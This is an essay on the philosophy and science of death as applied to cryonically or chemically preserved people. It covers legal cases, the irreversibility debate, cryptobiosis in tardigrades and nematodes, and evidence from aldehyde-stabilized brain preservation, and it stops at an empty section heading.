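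This fits many people's reactions to extreme cases. If surgeons kept a severed head going and it could still feel and blink, it would be odd to say that the person had died because the organism no longer functioned as a whole. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that people are embodied minds, meaning brains or parts of brains that can support consciousness. The ethicist Robert Veatch gives a moral argument. He thinks that asking whether someone has died is really asking whether it is time to stop treatment, hold a funeral and pass on their property, and that this time comes when the person has lost consciousness for good.

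The approach also implies that patients in an irreversible vegetative state are dead, although they still have cycles of sleep and waking, and many people reject that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no legal system has adopted the approach and nobody has a validated test for it.

Alex seems to count as dead on this view too. Her fixed neurons can't send signals, so her brain can't become conscious in its present state. But its wiring is more or less intact, so in a sense the machinery is still there, and not everyone who holds the view would agree that she has lost it. Stephen Kershnar defended the embodied-mind theory in *Constructing the death elephant* (2021), a University at Buffalo online discussion of the neurologist Alan Shewmon's work. He wrote that a coma, freezing or even temporary disassembly does not destroy the embodied mind.

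To conclude that a stored person is dead, a consciousness theorist has to say that a brain has the capacity for consciousness only if it could start working again, and that it isn't enough if someone could build a working brain out of it. This is a natural use of "capacity", since a dismantled aircraft can't fly even if every part is labelled and the manual is in the hangar. The organism view supports the conclusion more firmly, because on that view it doesn't matter how much of the brain structure that supports the mind is left.

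### Why stored people are legally dead

US states have based their legal criteria for death on the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law of 1980. Under the act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions", which covers most deaths, or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem", which covers patients whose circulation continues only because a ventilator supplies oxygen. Neither condition mentions memory or personality. The medical standards that the act relies on don't require doctors to consider what medicine might achieve centuries from now. When surgeons take organs after the heart stops, they rely on the even weaker condition that nobody is going to restart it.

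Cryonics patients are legally dead before preservation begins, because the organisations normally wait for a doctor to declare death. Starting earlier would mean replacing a living person's blood with antifreeze, which a prosecutor could treat as homicide.

Thomas Donaldson, who had described death as a name for many conditions that medicine can't yet treat, had an inoperable brain tumour that doctors expected to kill him by August 1993. He wanted a cryonics team to preserve him before the tumour destroyed more of his brain. In *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), he asked the California Court of Appeal to recognise a constitutional right to preservation before death, and to protect Carlos Mondragon, who was going to help him, from prosecution. The court wrote that Donaldson "wishes to die in order to live", and expressed sympathy but refused. According to McGill University, he lived until 2006,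 and the cryonics organisation Alcor then stored his body. If he had won, he might have given up more than a decade of ordinary life.

Donaldson's complaint alleged that preservation would irreversibly end his circulation and brain function, and that he would therefore be dead under California law. Because the complaint conceded this, the judges did not have to decide whether stored people are dead. The complaint also stated his hope that doctors would one day reanimate him, so he can only have meant that the loss was irreversible by present methods.

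Courts treat a body preserved after legal death as remains. Orville Richardson arranged in 2004 for Alcor to preserve his head. When he died in 2009, his siblings buried him instead, and Alcor sued for the body. Judge Mansfield of the Iowa Court of Appeals called the case a "dispute over a decedent's remains" and applied the state's laws on anatomical gifts, funerals and exhumation.

*Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, explains that the difficulty was that Richardson had paid Alcor to accept his supposed gift. The judges decided that a reasonable payment didn't stop it from being a gift if he had intended one. Alcor won, and noted in *Iowa Court of Appeals Upholds Cryopreservation Wishes* (2010) that a California court had applied the same kind of law to cryonics in 1992. The law therefore gave Richardson's wishes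 the same kind of protection as those of someone who leaves a body to a medical school, but gave him no rights as a patient.

In 2016, a 14-year-old in England with terminal cancer, known as JS, asked the High Court to let her mother arrange her cryonic preservation. Her estranged father had misgivings. The judge gave the mother sole authority over the body but stressed that he was not approving or encouraging cryonics. The practice is legal in England but falls outside the Human Tissue Act 2004, so the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the storage of human tissue, has no power over it (Law & Religion UK, *Cryonics and the law*, 2016). In *Cryonics in the Courtroom*, Huxtable (2017) counted 352 people in storage worldwide. He considers the preserved JS dead, but writes that she would be "dead no more" if the procedure worked and she were reanimated.

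None of this is strong evidence about what death is, because the law has practical reasons to count stored people as dead. Huxtable points out that doubt about their status would affect marriages, estates, taxes and life insurance. Many customers pay for their storage through life insurance, so a court that declared them alive might cut off that funding.

### Leaving irreversibility out of the definition

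Both philosophical definitions and the American act include the word "irreversible", which is a problem for anyone who says that Alex is dead. If someone revives her in three hundred years, her loss of function will have been reversible all along, so by these definitions she will never have died. The philosopher Bernard Gert (2006) accepted this. He thought death is irreversible by definition, so reviving someone from freezing would show that the person hadn't died. The neurologist James Bernat takes the same view in a passage quoted in *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*: "if the event of death were reversible it would not be death".

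Someone who keeps the word can therefore call Alex dead only if they are confident that revival is impossible, and they can't cite her death as the reason it is impossible. Cryonics Archive's *He's Dead, Jim* criticizes opponents of cryonics for defining death as the impossibility of revival and then arguing that nobody can revive cryonics patients because the patients are dead.

The philosopher David Hershenov argued in 2003 that the definition of death should not mention irreversibility. If a person were dead only when their functions could not return, whether they were dead would depend on future technology or on unknown laws of biology.

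Calling a stored person dead might mean that nobody can restore them with existing equipment. Oderberg imagines a drowning victim who has stopped breathing and is in exactly the same physical condition in 1650 and in 2018. By that standard, the victim would be dead in 1650 and alive in 2018.

If "cannot" also covers future technology, whether Alex is dead today depends on what engineers invent centuries from now. Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes discuss this in *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death*, on the Blog of the APA. If the future is settled, there is a fact about whether she is dead, but nobody can know it yet. If the future is open, there may be no fact at all. Either way, her being dead would depend on events outside her, just as a player can stop being the second-tallest in a team because someone else leaves, whereas most people assume that whether an animal is dead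 depends on the animal itself.

The remaining possibility is that the laws of nature rule out restoring her functions. No invention could then change her status. But doctors could be sure that a patient had died only if they knew what every physically possible treatment could do, and no doctor knows this. Merkle's criterion has the same drawback, which may be acceptable in a criterion meant to mark the outer limit of medicine. It is less acceptable in an account of the ordinary concept of death, which people applied to corpses for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry.

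According to Buben and Stokes, Hershenov's solution is to accept that someone can really die and later live again. On this view, Alex is dead because of her present condition, and anyone who repaired her brain would bring a dead woman back to life. Calling her dead no longer implies that cryonics or brain preservation will fail. Buben and Stokes think that law and medicine could continue much as before, because a return after decades or centuries is so unlikely that it can be ignored until it happens.

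The argument removes an obstacle to calling Alex dead but doesn't prove it. That conclusion also requires the organism or consciousness definition of death, without the word "irreversible". Hershenov apparently doesn't count everyone in storage as dead. A participant in the University at Buffalo discussion who signs as David H, evidently Hershenov, describes a frozen creature as "neither alive nor dead" because it is disposed to resume its life processes on thawing.

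Gligorov (2023), in *Is Death Irreversible?*, argues for keeping "irreversible" in the definition of death because death as it actually occurs is irreversible, and that the word refers to what is currently possible. This view also makes Alex dead today. But it seems to imply that an invention in the year 2300 could change her from dead to not dead while her brain sat untouched in its jar. In the Buffalo discussion, Neil Feit objects to a related proposal by Shewmon on the grounds that two bodies identical molecule for molecule can't differ in whether they are alive or dead. If he is right, it is hard to see how an unchanged brain could be dead on one date and not dead on another.

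Even if Alex is dead, she may still exist. The philosopher Fred Feldman believes that people can continue to exist after death as corpses. He named the opposite view, that people stop existing when they die, the "termination thesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if Feldman is right, people could exist indefinitely by having their corpses preserved, though this is not the kind of survival most cryonics customers want. Supporters of the termination thesis have to explain how Alex could stop existing and then start again. If she couldn't, even a perfect repair would produce someone new who had her memories.

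Her keeper's duties are also a separate question. On Merkle's account they end when she dies, but if the dead can return, a keeper might owe a dead woman nearly as much care as a living one.

### Patients in reversible arrest

In 2015 doctors resuscitated Benjamin Schreiber, who was serving a life sentence in Iowa. He later argued in court that his sentence had ended when he died, so the state should release him. The court rejected this because he was clearly not dead. His argument would be stronger if death didn't have to be irreversible.

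Defenders of the information view can use cases like this to argue that the reasoning about Alex would make death far too common. Surgeons already induce a similar state in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. The New Republic's *Cryogenic Preservation Is Changing What It Means to Be Dead* describes a plan by doctors in Pittsburgh to go further with patients likely to die of gunshot and knife wounds. The doctors would replace the patients' blood with icy saltwater and cool them to 50 °F (10 °C) to improve their chances of survival. If death is simply the end of integrated functioning, these doctors would be killing their patients and then resurrecting them.

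Someone who thinks Alex is dead could accept that patients in this kind of surgery are dead for half an hour, but then a patient's will would take effect during the operation. Buben and Stokes's reassurance doesn't help here, because it depends on resurrection being rare, and in this kind of surgery it would be routine.

The earlier definition of death as the loss of a capacity works better. The cooled patient still has the capacity, because the heart and neurons are intact and start working again, without being rebuilt, when the surgeons warm the blood and restore its flow. Oderberg's drowning victim also has the capacity in both centuries, whether or not anyone nearby knows how to use it, so this definition avoids Hershenov's problem about technology. Alex's neurons, however, have lost the capacity. The information view's reply therefore works against definitions of death as the stopping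 of a function, but not against this one.

Cryonics Archive's *Matters of Life and Death* makes a broader version of the reply, arguing that if every unconscious person with an uncertain prognosis were dead, intensive care units would regularly look after dead people. This is true, but it doesn't address the argument that Alex is dead, which is based on the state of her cells, not on doubts about her prospects.

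A more serious difficulty is that the line between restarting a body and rebuilding it is not sharp. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* describes how machines can already circulate oxygen for a patient whose heart has stopped, and can even reanimate a heart outside the body. Future treatments may repair individual cells. Restarting becomes rebuilding somewhere between warming a patient's blood and cutting the crosslinks throughout a brain, but it is hard to say where. Alex's case is clearly one of rebuilding, since most of the proteins in her brain would need repair.

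Existing cryonics patients are harder to classify, because antifreeze and cold do not bind their proteins together as an aldehyde does. German and colleagues' slices of mouse brain worked again after rewarming, without molecular repair, so they must have kept the capacity throughout. If a whole human brain were preserved equally well, preservation would not have killed the patient, even if a doctor had declared death beforehand. But preservation in practice does more damage, and nobody knows whether enough of a real patient's cells could work again. Some of these patients may be dead and others not, although they all have the same legal status.

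## The view that a stored person is neither alive nor dead

A tardigrade is an eight-legged animal with a brain of several lobes, usually less than half a millimetre long. When its surroundings dry out, it dries out too and stops moving, eating and growing, sometimes for years. It resumes all three once it is wet again. The biochemist David Keilin coined the word "cryptobiosis" in 1959 for this condition, which he defined as the state of an organism that shows no visible sign of life and whose metabolic activity "becomes hardly measurable, or comes reversibly to a standstill".

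Several philosophers and at least one biologist think that a dried tardigrade is neither alive nor dead. If they are right, a person could in principle be in the same state, but that doesn't settle whether Alex is.

### Animals that stop and start again

The tardigrade is a puzzle only if its metabolism stops completely, because an animal whose metabolism is merely too slow to measure is alive. Long before Keilin, scientists argued about whether it stops. In 1858 and 1859, the learned societies and newspapers of Paris split into "resurrectionists", who thought that life processes stopped in such animals, and "anti-resurrectionists", who thought that these processes only slowed down.

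The evidence now favours the resurrectionists. The philosopher Cody Gilmore's *When do things die?* describes experiments from the early 1950s in which Paul Becquerel cooled dried tardigrades to less than a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero and revived them after about two hours. Practically no chemistry can happen at that temperature. The biologist James Clegg calculated that animals that are dry but not so cold can have too little water left to hydrate their proteins, and metabolism is impossible without that hydration. Gilmore's *What it is to die* discusses a direct test, in which researchers supply an animal with radioactive glucose and look for the carbon dioxide that it would produce by using it. The test can detect metabolism at 0.01% of the normal rate, and it has detected none in dried nematodes, which are small worms. It would miss a lower rate, but nobody has evidence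 of one.

Nematodes also hold the record for the longest suspension of an animal. Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues (2023), in *A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost*, describe *Panagrolaimus kolymaensis*, which they revived from a gopher's burrow about 40 metres underground near the Kolyma River. They radiocarbon-dated plant material from the burrow to between 45,839 and 47,769 years ago. They inferred the worms' age from that of the plants, which assumes the ground never thawed in between, as the geology suggests. The revived worms reproduced without males, and the team bred more than 100 generations. Researchers have also revived a rotifer, another microscopic animal, of the genus *Adineta* from Siberian permafrost radiocarbon-dated to about 24,000 years ago.

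But suspended animals can also die. Shatilovich and colleagues dried larvae of *C. elegans*, a nematode common in laboratories, and found that most of those left at room temperature died within about ten days. Dried larvae stored at −80 °C showed no significant loss of viability after 480 days and later had normal numbers of offspring. The larvae at room temperature were already dry and inactive when they lost the ability to recover, which is a problem for the view that dying is simply the end of activity.

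### Patients with silent brains

No one has put an adult human into cryptobiosis and brought them back. The nearest thing is deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool a patient and stop their circulation. Some surgeons stop it only after the brain has gone electrically silent. In *Intraoperative electroencephalogram guided deep hypothermia*, Murashita and Pochettino report on 157 patients of a single surgeon, who monitored the brain activity of 141 of them and kept cooling until the recording showed no waves. *Determination of brain temperatures for safe circulatory arrest during cardiovascular operation* describes another 56 patients, whose circulation was stopped for 14 to 109 minutes.

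Some patients lose mental abilities after the operation, but the circulatory arrest may not be the cause. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarizes a comparison of 29 patients who had the arrest with 33 who had surgery without it. Cognitive deficits, including some memory loss, followed in 11 of the 29 and 13 of the 33, and were no more likely after a longer arrest. A study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

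Surgical patients whose brains have been cooled until they are electrically silent are still metabolising slowly, unlike a tardigrade in cryptobiosis. In experiments on dogs, the brain still used about a third of its normal oxygen at 18 °C, and about a twentieth at 8 °C. Someone who thinks that life is metabolism can therefore call the patients alive. The surgery is a more useful example for someone who thinks that a human life depends on consciousness, because the patient's consciousness has stopped but can start again, much as the tardigrade's metabolism can.

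### Alive, dead or neither

Gilmore presents the dried tardigrade as a paradox. It seems not to be alive, because it isn't doing anything that living things do. It also seems not to be dead, because it is undamaged and will be active again when it gets wet. Yet everything seems to be either alive or dead. These three claims can't all be true, and each of the main views rejects a different one.

Steven Luper thinks a dried tardigrade is still alive. In the 2026 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on death, he suggests calling an organism "viable" if it has the capacity for vital activities and "vital" if it is using that capacity. The tardigrade is viable but not vital, and on his view viability is enough for life. This preserves the ordinary idea that to die is to stop being alive.

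The hardest case for Luper is the worm from the burrow, which on his view would have been alive for some 46,000 years while doing nothing. Gilmore argues that being alive is the same as living, and that living is like digesting, breathing or photosynthesizing. Being able to digest is not the same as digesting, so an animal that could live but is completely inactive is not living. Gilmore admits that this argument is far from conclusive. Luper could reply that "alive" is more like "sighted", since people remain sighted when they close their eyes. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen is attracted to the idea that a frozen cat's life continues, but he doesn't think that someone who denies that the cat is alive is misusing the word. Luper himself allows that one could reserve "alive" for things that are both viable and vital, though that would mean giving up the ordinary idea about dying. He and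 Gilmore disagree largely about which word to use, and they agree that the tardigrade is not dead.

Jack Wilson classified cryptobiotic organisms as dead in *Biological Individuality* (1999). The simplest argument for this is that nothing is alive without vital processes, and every organism is either alive or dead. John Lizza's *Defining Death* (not the brain preservation essay of the same title) lists the second claim among the standard assumptions of biological accounts of death. But if Wilson is right, a dried tardigrade is dead even though all its organs and most of its large molecules are still in place, and a few drops of water can bring it back to life. Someone who follows Hershenov in dropping irreversibility from the definition of death could accept that dead things sometimes live again, but would also have to accept that this happens whenever rain revives tardigrades in dry moss.

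Fred Feldman, Gilmore and several other philosophers conclude that a cryptobiotic tardigrade is neither alive nor dead. The biologist Clegg likewise recognises three states of organisms, "alive; dead; and cryptobiotic". DeGrazia (2021) extends the idea to people in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, writing that someone frozen while still living "seems neither alive nor dead".

Gilmore answers the objection that "dead" just means "not alive" with the example of a toaster, which isn't alive but isn't dead either, because it never died. Like "green" and "red", the two words can't both apply to the same thing, but it's possible that neither does. A critic could still claim that anything that was once alive must be either alive or dead from then on. Gilmore responds with the example of an amoeba that splits into two new amoebas. The original no longer exists and so isn't alive, but many philosophers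 deny that it died. Hershenov finds it absurd to say that an amoeba that has stopped existing isn't dead.

### How an animal can stop living without dying

Gilmore defines being alive and dying separately. An organism is alive when it is undergoing vital processes, which means roughly that it is taking matter and energy from its surroundings and using them to maintain itself. It keeps much the same shape while its material gradually changes. Gilmore leaves open which processes are necessary, because they may depend on the kind of organism. Perhaps an adult human being can't be alive without brain function, although an early embryo, which has no brain, can.

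An organism dies when it ceases to be either undergoing these processes or capable of undergoing them. A dried tardigrade has the capacity without the processes, so it is not alive and has not died. The three views can be compared as follows:

| | Vital processes | Capacity for them | Luper | Wilson | Gilmore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Active tardigrade** | Yes | Yes | Alive | Alive | Alive |
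| **Dried tardigrade** | No | Yes | Alive | Dead | Neither |
| **Crushed tardigrade** | No | No | Dead | Dead | Dead |

Suppose that a tardigrade dries out on Monday, gets wet on Wednesday, and is active until a rock crushes it on Friday. According to Gilmore, it stopped being alive on Monday. But to die is to become dead, and it wasn't dead on Monday or Tuesday, so it didn't die until Friday. If the rock had fallen on Tuesday instead, the tardigrade would still have stopped being alive on Monday, but it would have died on Tuesday, when it lost the capacity to recover. The *C. elegans* larvae that died at room temperature seem to be real examples of the second case, provided that drying had stopped their metabolism.

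The account also implies that if a fully formed frozen animal popped into existence and then shattered, it would have died without ever having been alive. Gilmore accepts this because he thinks two frozen animals that go through exactly the same internal changes can't differ in whether they die. He makes an exception for the amoeba, which loses its capacity to live when it divides.

If Gilmore is right, the end of life may matter less morally than people assume. He points out that taking organs from a suspended patient who could still recover would presumably be just as wrong as taking them from a living one. To justify neglecting a stored person, a keeper would therefore have to show that the person is dead, not just that the person isn't alive.

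### What counts as being capable

This account depends largely on what "capable" means, and Gilmore tests several definitions. One is that an organism is capable of living if existing technology could restart it. Gilmore rejects this definition because, as Oderberg's example of the drowning victim illustrated, whether someone has died can't depend on the date alone.

A suspended organism can still be capable of living after something has happened that rules out its living again. Gilmore imagines such an organism on a ledge below a granite cliff. A uranium atom in the rock decays at random and dislodges a block the size of a house, which is now certain to destroy the organism. If an organism were capable of living only as long as nothing that had happened so far ruled out its living again, this one would die when the atom decayed, several seconds before the block reached it and before anything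 had happened to it.

Feldman avoids this result by counting only internal changes. He suggests that an organism dies when such changes make it physically impossible for it ever to live again. Gilmore objects that this makes dying too difficult. He describes a frozen bacterium that would have become active again if thawed, until its chromosome and many of its proteins broke into pieces. If thawed now, it would decompose, so it seems to have died when the damage occurred. But it is probably physically possible for a sufficiently advanced machine to put every molecule back, and if so, Feldman's definition implies that the bacterium has not died. By the same reasoning, Lenin may not have died in 1924, if it is physically possible to repair his embalmed body.

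Gilmore compares dying with a car breaking down. Unlike a parked car with its engine off, a broken car has lost the capacity to run, even if a mechanic could fix it. Similarly, an organism can lose the capacity to live even though it remains physically possible to restore that capacity.

Feldman and Gilmore agree about the tardigrade, but their definitions classify Alex differently. Suppose that it is physically possible to repair her brain, and that the person who woke up would be her. On Feldman's definition she has not died, though she isn't alive either. This is close to Merkle's criterion, which also depends on what physics allows. On Gilmore's definition she is dead, like the damaged bacterium, because she couldn't think or metabolise again until someone had repaired most of her brain. Anyone who cites the tardigrade as a precedent for Alex therefore needs a looser notion of capacity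 than Gilmore's, and has to explain why it wouldn't also cover Lenin. Merkle's explanation is that too little of the information in Lenin's brain may be left.

Gilmore acknowledges that his notion of being "capable of living" is vague. A historian who finds one well-preserved gun in a rusty collection might truthfully say that it is capable of firing, while a safety instructor might truthfully say that the same gun isn't, because it hasn't been cocked. "Capable of living" may vary in a similar way, and Gilmore thinks that we can do no better than point to clear examples. The vagueness doesn't help Alex much, since reviving her would take far more than cocking a gun does. It does matter for a cryonics patient whose cells are mostly intact and need only minor repairs.

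### Ceasing to be dead before coming back to life

There is a further question about people who do lose the capacity to live. If someone repairs them, when do they stop being dead?

The philosopher Jay Rosenberg held that to be dead is to have died. This implies that a person who died and came back to life would still be dead. Feldman's definition is better because it says that something is dead if it has died and has not been alive since. Gilmore found a problem with this definition too. He imagines an organism that dies of old age and begins to decay. Scientists freeze it and then, without thawing it, reverse the damage molecule by molecule. When they finish, the organism is an exact duplicate of another frozen organism that was healthy when it froze. The other organism is in cryptobiosis and so, according to Feldman, is not dead. But Feldman's definition implies that the repaired one is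 still dead, because it has not been alive since it died.

Gilmore corrects this by counting something as dead if it has died and has not since regained the capacity to live. The repaired organism stops being dead as soon as the repairs restore that capacity, even if it stays frozen for another thousand years.

This would matter for a cryonics patient who was already dead when the storage began. Suppose that engineers in 2300 repair the patient's body but leave it frozen. By Gilmore's definition, the patient has gone from being dead to being neither alive nor dead, without waking up. A patient frozen in perfect health would enter the same condition by ceasing to live. The definition also implies that the repairs, rather than the thawing, bring the damaged patient back from the dead.

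### The "third state"

Advocates of cryonics have long wanted a word for the condition of people in storage. In 1988 Brian Wowk proposed "ametabolic coma" and "biostatic coma". Jerry Leaf and Hugh Hixon objected to "ametabolic coma" because the term already had a different meaning; a coma patient normally has a metabolism. *The Third State* (2026), an essay on the terminology, credits Mike Darwin with what was apparently the first use of "third state", in 1983, and argues for recognising such a state alongside life and death. For everyday use, it recommends saying that a person is "in biostasis".

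According to the essay, people in the third state are not alive because they have no metabolism, and not dead because their brains still encode the information that makes them who they are. The state is meant to include people preserved by cold, people with aldehyde-fixed brains, and even people who exist only as digital data. The essay compares the state to plasma, which didn't fit the old division of matter into solids, liquids and gases, and to a switched-off computer that still has its files.

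This resembles Clegg's third category but has different conditions for membership. Clegg's cryptobiotic animals become active again when they get wet. The essay concedes that cryonics patients, especially chemically preserved ones, can't simply restart and that "massive repair will be needed". Alex is therefore less like a switched-off computer than like Merkle's computer after its fall from the seventh floor, with its files intact and its machinery broken. By Gilmore's standard, the fallen computer has lost its capacity to run. A separate argument would be needed to show that fixed tissue or a file could have the capacity to live in some other sense, and the essay relies on Merkle's criterion instead of providing one. Someone who rejects that criterion can accept all of the essay's physical claims about Alex and still call her dead.

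The essay is more convincing when it argues that "alive or dead" combines several independent facts: whether a person has a metabolism, whether they are conscious, and whether the information in their brain survives. But three yes-or-no facts allow up to eight combinations, not three states. An anaesthetised patient has a metabolism and the information but no consciousness. A body on a ventilator whose brain has decomposed has only a metabolism. Alex, if the fixative worked, has only the information. Stating these facts separately would describe her more accurately than adding a third label to "alive" and "dead", and people could still disagree about which fact decides whether she is dead.

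The label does name a possible condition. If Alex's brain still contains the information, that is true whether or not anyone ever revives her. But the essay also uses the label with some hope. It compares the third state to a bridge on which traffic has stopped, "waiting for travel to resume", though an intact bridge doesn't guarantee any future traffic. It also says that patients retain the information only if their preservation was good enough. A tardigrade can easily be checked by adding water, but nobody can yet establish whether a particular patient was preserved well enough. Calling everyone in storage a member of the third state therefore assumes a success that no one has confirmed.

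## Whether preserved brains keep the information that matters

The most convincing evidence that preservation keeps memories would be reading one out of a preserved brain. As of late 2026, nobody has reported doing this in any species. Researchers have shown the weaker result that they can still trace the wiring under an electron microscope in samples from a few preserved animal brains. The most important question for Alex is whether someone could infer what she remembered from the structure that survives. The evidence on that is indirect, and neuroscientists disagree about it.

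### How the fixation method works and what it costs

Aldehyde-stabilized preservation delivers its chemicals through the brain's own blood vessels. The team first flushes out the blood, because blood and clots left in the vessels could stop the chemicals from spreading evenly (*Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain*). This step may not always be necessary. *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking*, a study of human donors, used a washout solution in the first two cases and then found that the fixative cleared the vessels on its own. Some washout solutions also contain detergents to help break up clots, and these can damage the fatty membranes around cells.

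Next, the fixative glutaraldehyde crosslinks proteins, which stops decay and holds the cells in shape. The crosslinks also mean that the brain can't simply be restarted, and the differences in electrical charge that neurons use for signalling disappear. Fats are preserved less well than proteins. In one preserved pig brain, some had formed abnormal clumps inside cells.

The team then replaces much of the water with antifreeze. They have to do this slowly, because antifreeze crosses the lining of the brain's blood vessels more slowly than water leaves through it, and the brain dries out and shrinks if they rush. They have time because fixation has stopped the tissue from decaying. Aurelia Song, who published the method in 2015 as Robert McIntyre, writes in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026) that getting the antifreeze through that lining was the hardest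 part of about nine months of development, and that running the pumps for longer wasn't enough.

Finally, the brain is stored cold. A fixed brain would keep its shape for decades in a jar of fluid, but Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, note that some of its molecules gradually become harder to detect with antibodies. Cold storage is meant to slow such changes. The 2015 version used −135 °C, at which the tissue turns to glass. Nectome, which Song co-founded, now plans to store people at −32 °C, with enough antifreeze to prevent ice.

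Cryonics by vitrification alone uses no fixative. This avoids the artificial crosslinks and keeps open the possibility that the tissue could work again, but it makes dehydration much harder to prevent. M22, a widely used antifreeze mixture, has about 100 times the osmotic concentration of blood plasma, so it draws water very strongly. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary by an advocate of aldehyde fixation, a brain successfully filled with M22 loses half its weight or more. Practitioners take the shrinkage as a sign that the antifreeze has reached the tissue.

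German and colleagues ran into the same problem when they moved from slices of mouse brain to whole brains. Raising the antifreeze concentration gradually left the brains at 44.5% of their normal mass, with no response at their synapses. Starting at full strength left them at 55.7%. Alternating between strong and weak solutions kept the mass normal, but the brains then swelled when the team washed the antifreeze out, so the team settled for a protocol with moderate shrinkage. Even in the successful slices, one type of synapse showed stronger long-term potentiation after rewarming, which *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices* points out is not necessarily a good sign.

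### Rabbit and pig brains under the microscope

In 2010 the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth founded the Brain Preservation Foundation and offered a prize for preserving a whole mammal brain so that its connectome would probably last at least a century. The connectome is the complete pattern of connections between neurons. To pass, a brain had to be traceable, meaning that someone could use three-dimensional images to follow each synapse back to the neurons it connects.

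McIntyre and Fahy's rabbit and pig brains won. The animals were unconscious but alive when pumps took over from their hearts, so their brains spent almost no time without circulation. Hayworth watched much of the work and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers before leaving them. He then imaged them himself at a resolution of 8 to 16 nanometres. A synapse is typically about 100 nanometres wide. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who maps connectomes, traced neurons through the images and agreed that the brains had passed.

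The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes how Hayworth chose a more or less random location in each of four thin sections of the pig brain. The synapses looked as good as those in ordinary samples for connectome research, and the neurons' branches "appear traceable". Clumps of fat didn't seem to interfere with tracing.

This is good evidence, but it covers very little tissue. The eight published sets of pig images together cover just under a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, or roughly a billionth of the brain. Almost any sample would have shown torn axons if the method had torn them everywhere, but a small region that the fixative never reached could easily go unnoticed. Hayworth did also look for visible damage while the brain was being cut up, and found none. No set of images is more than 46 thousandths of a millimetre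 long, and axons can run for centimetres, so nobody could use the images to follow a long axon from end to end.

No one tested a century of storage. The rabbit brain was taken out of cold storage the next day, according to *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*. The argument that it would last longer is that chemical reactions practically stop at −135 °C, which few people dispute.

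When the Brain Preservation Foundation announced the pig prize in 2018, it made clear that nobody had revived anything. The foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* calls the result of fixation a "very, very dead brain" by ordinary standards and says that revival would have to come through emulation. It also says that one laboratory success did not justify offering the method to patients.

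### The first fifteen minutes after death

McIntyre started on the prize-winning animals while they were alive, but no country is known to let a team do this with a patient. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, a systematic review, describes how flow through the smallest blood vessels progressively worsens after circulation stops. Within minutes it becomes difficult to get fixative to Alex's synapses, so her team has much less time than the state of the synapses would suggest.

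Song had hoped for a two-hour window. Experiments on rats reduced it to twelve minutes, with a blood thinner given before death. In 2026 a Nectome team led by Song, Anna LaVergne and Borys Wróbel released a preprint on pigs it had preserved after cardiac arrest to imitate a physician-assisted death. The surgeons put a tube into the heart about ten minutes after it stopped (*Huge leap for brain preservation*), flushed out the blood, then pumped in the fixative and antifreeze.

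According to the preprint, preservation must start within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports that brains preserved within this window had clear synapses, intact membranes and branches that the team could trace in three dimensions. The limit comes from clotting, which can prevent blood flow from returning even with a pump (*Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, 2026). Starting at around 18 minutes is therefore too late. In Song's published comparison of two pig brains whose preservation began a few minutes apart, the later one has large pale gaps in the tissue where too little fluid got through.

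Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched Song's team preserve a rat. The team waited five minutes after its heart stopped before starting the procedure, which took nine hours. They stored half of the brain at −32 °C and put the other half in an oven at 60 °C for twelve hours to speed up any decay. Critch used a random number generator to pick four slices from each half and had a laboratory at Berkeley image them. After consulting several neuroscientists, he concluded that both halves were traceable and nearly identical in quality.

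The oven test gives some idea of how long a brain would last. In *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever use the rule of thumb that cooling something by 10 °C halves the speed of its chemical reactions. By this rule, twelve hours at 60 °C is equivalent to eight days at room temperature, or about ten months at −32 °C. That is much less than the centuries Nectome has in mind. But if a fixed brain keeps its shape for thirty years in a jar at 20 °C, the same rule gives about 1,100 years at −32 °C. The preprint estimates that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1% in 6,000 years at about −35 °C. This estimate is calculated from chemical stability, and no experiment has tested it over anything like that period.

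Human results are much worse. Song's best case was a 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS, who had an assisted death and donated his body to research. The team began pumping in fluid about 90 minutes after he died. None reached some parts of his brain, and Hayworth didn't think even the better parts were traceable. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes another case, in which pathologists removed a woman's brain 20 hours after her death and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. A biopsy still showed synapses, but the tissue around them was full of holes.

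No one has published evidence of a whole human brain preserved to the foundation's standard. If Alex's team started within about twelve minutes, the pig results give some reason to think that her neural connections are intact. If they took an hour and a half, her brain would probably be more like that of the man with ALS, and today's methods couldn't trace its connections. That would not prove she was dead in Merkle's sense, because a better microscope or better inference might still recover them.

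Nectome has a financial interest in how people interpret this evidence. Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* that the company had raised more than $200,000 in deposits from would-be customers. The MIT Media Lab ended its subcontract with Nectome after press coverage of how the company promoted the technology. In 2026 Nectome began selling preservations in advance, and a prospective buyer commenting on the announcement mentioned a price of $100,000. After the rat demonstration, Critch recommended the company for a $550,000 investment, which it received.

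The company's announcement, Song's *Less Dead* (2026), says that the company has evidence that it preserves "all the information that would be needed for revival". The images show only that the wiring survives in animals. The rest of the claim depends on a theory about where memories are stored. Song is open about relying on current neuroscience for that step, but a customer could easily miss the difference between what the images show and what is inferred from the theory.

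### What vitrification did to Stephen Coles's brain

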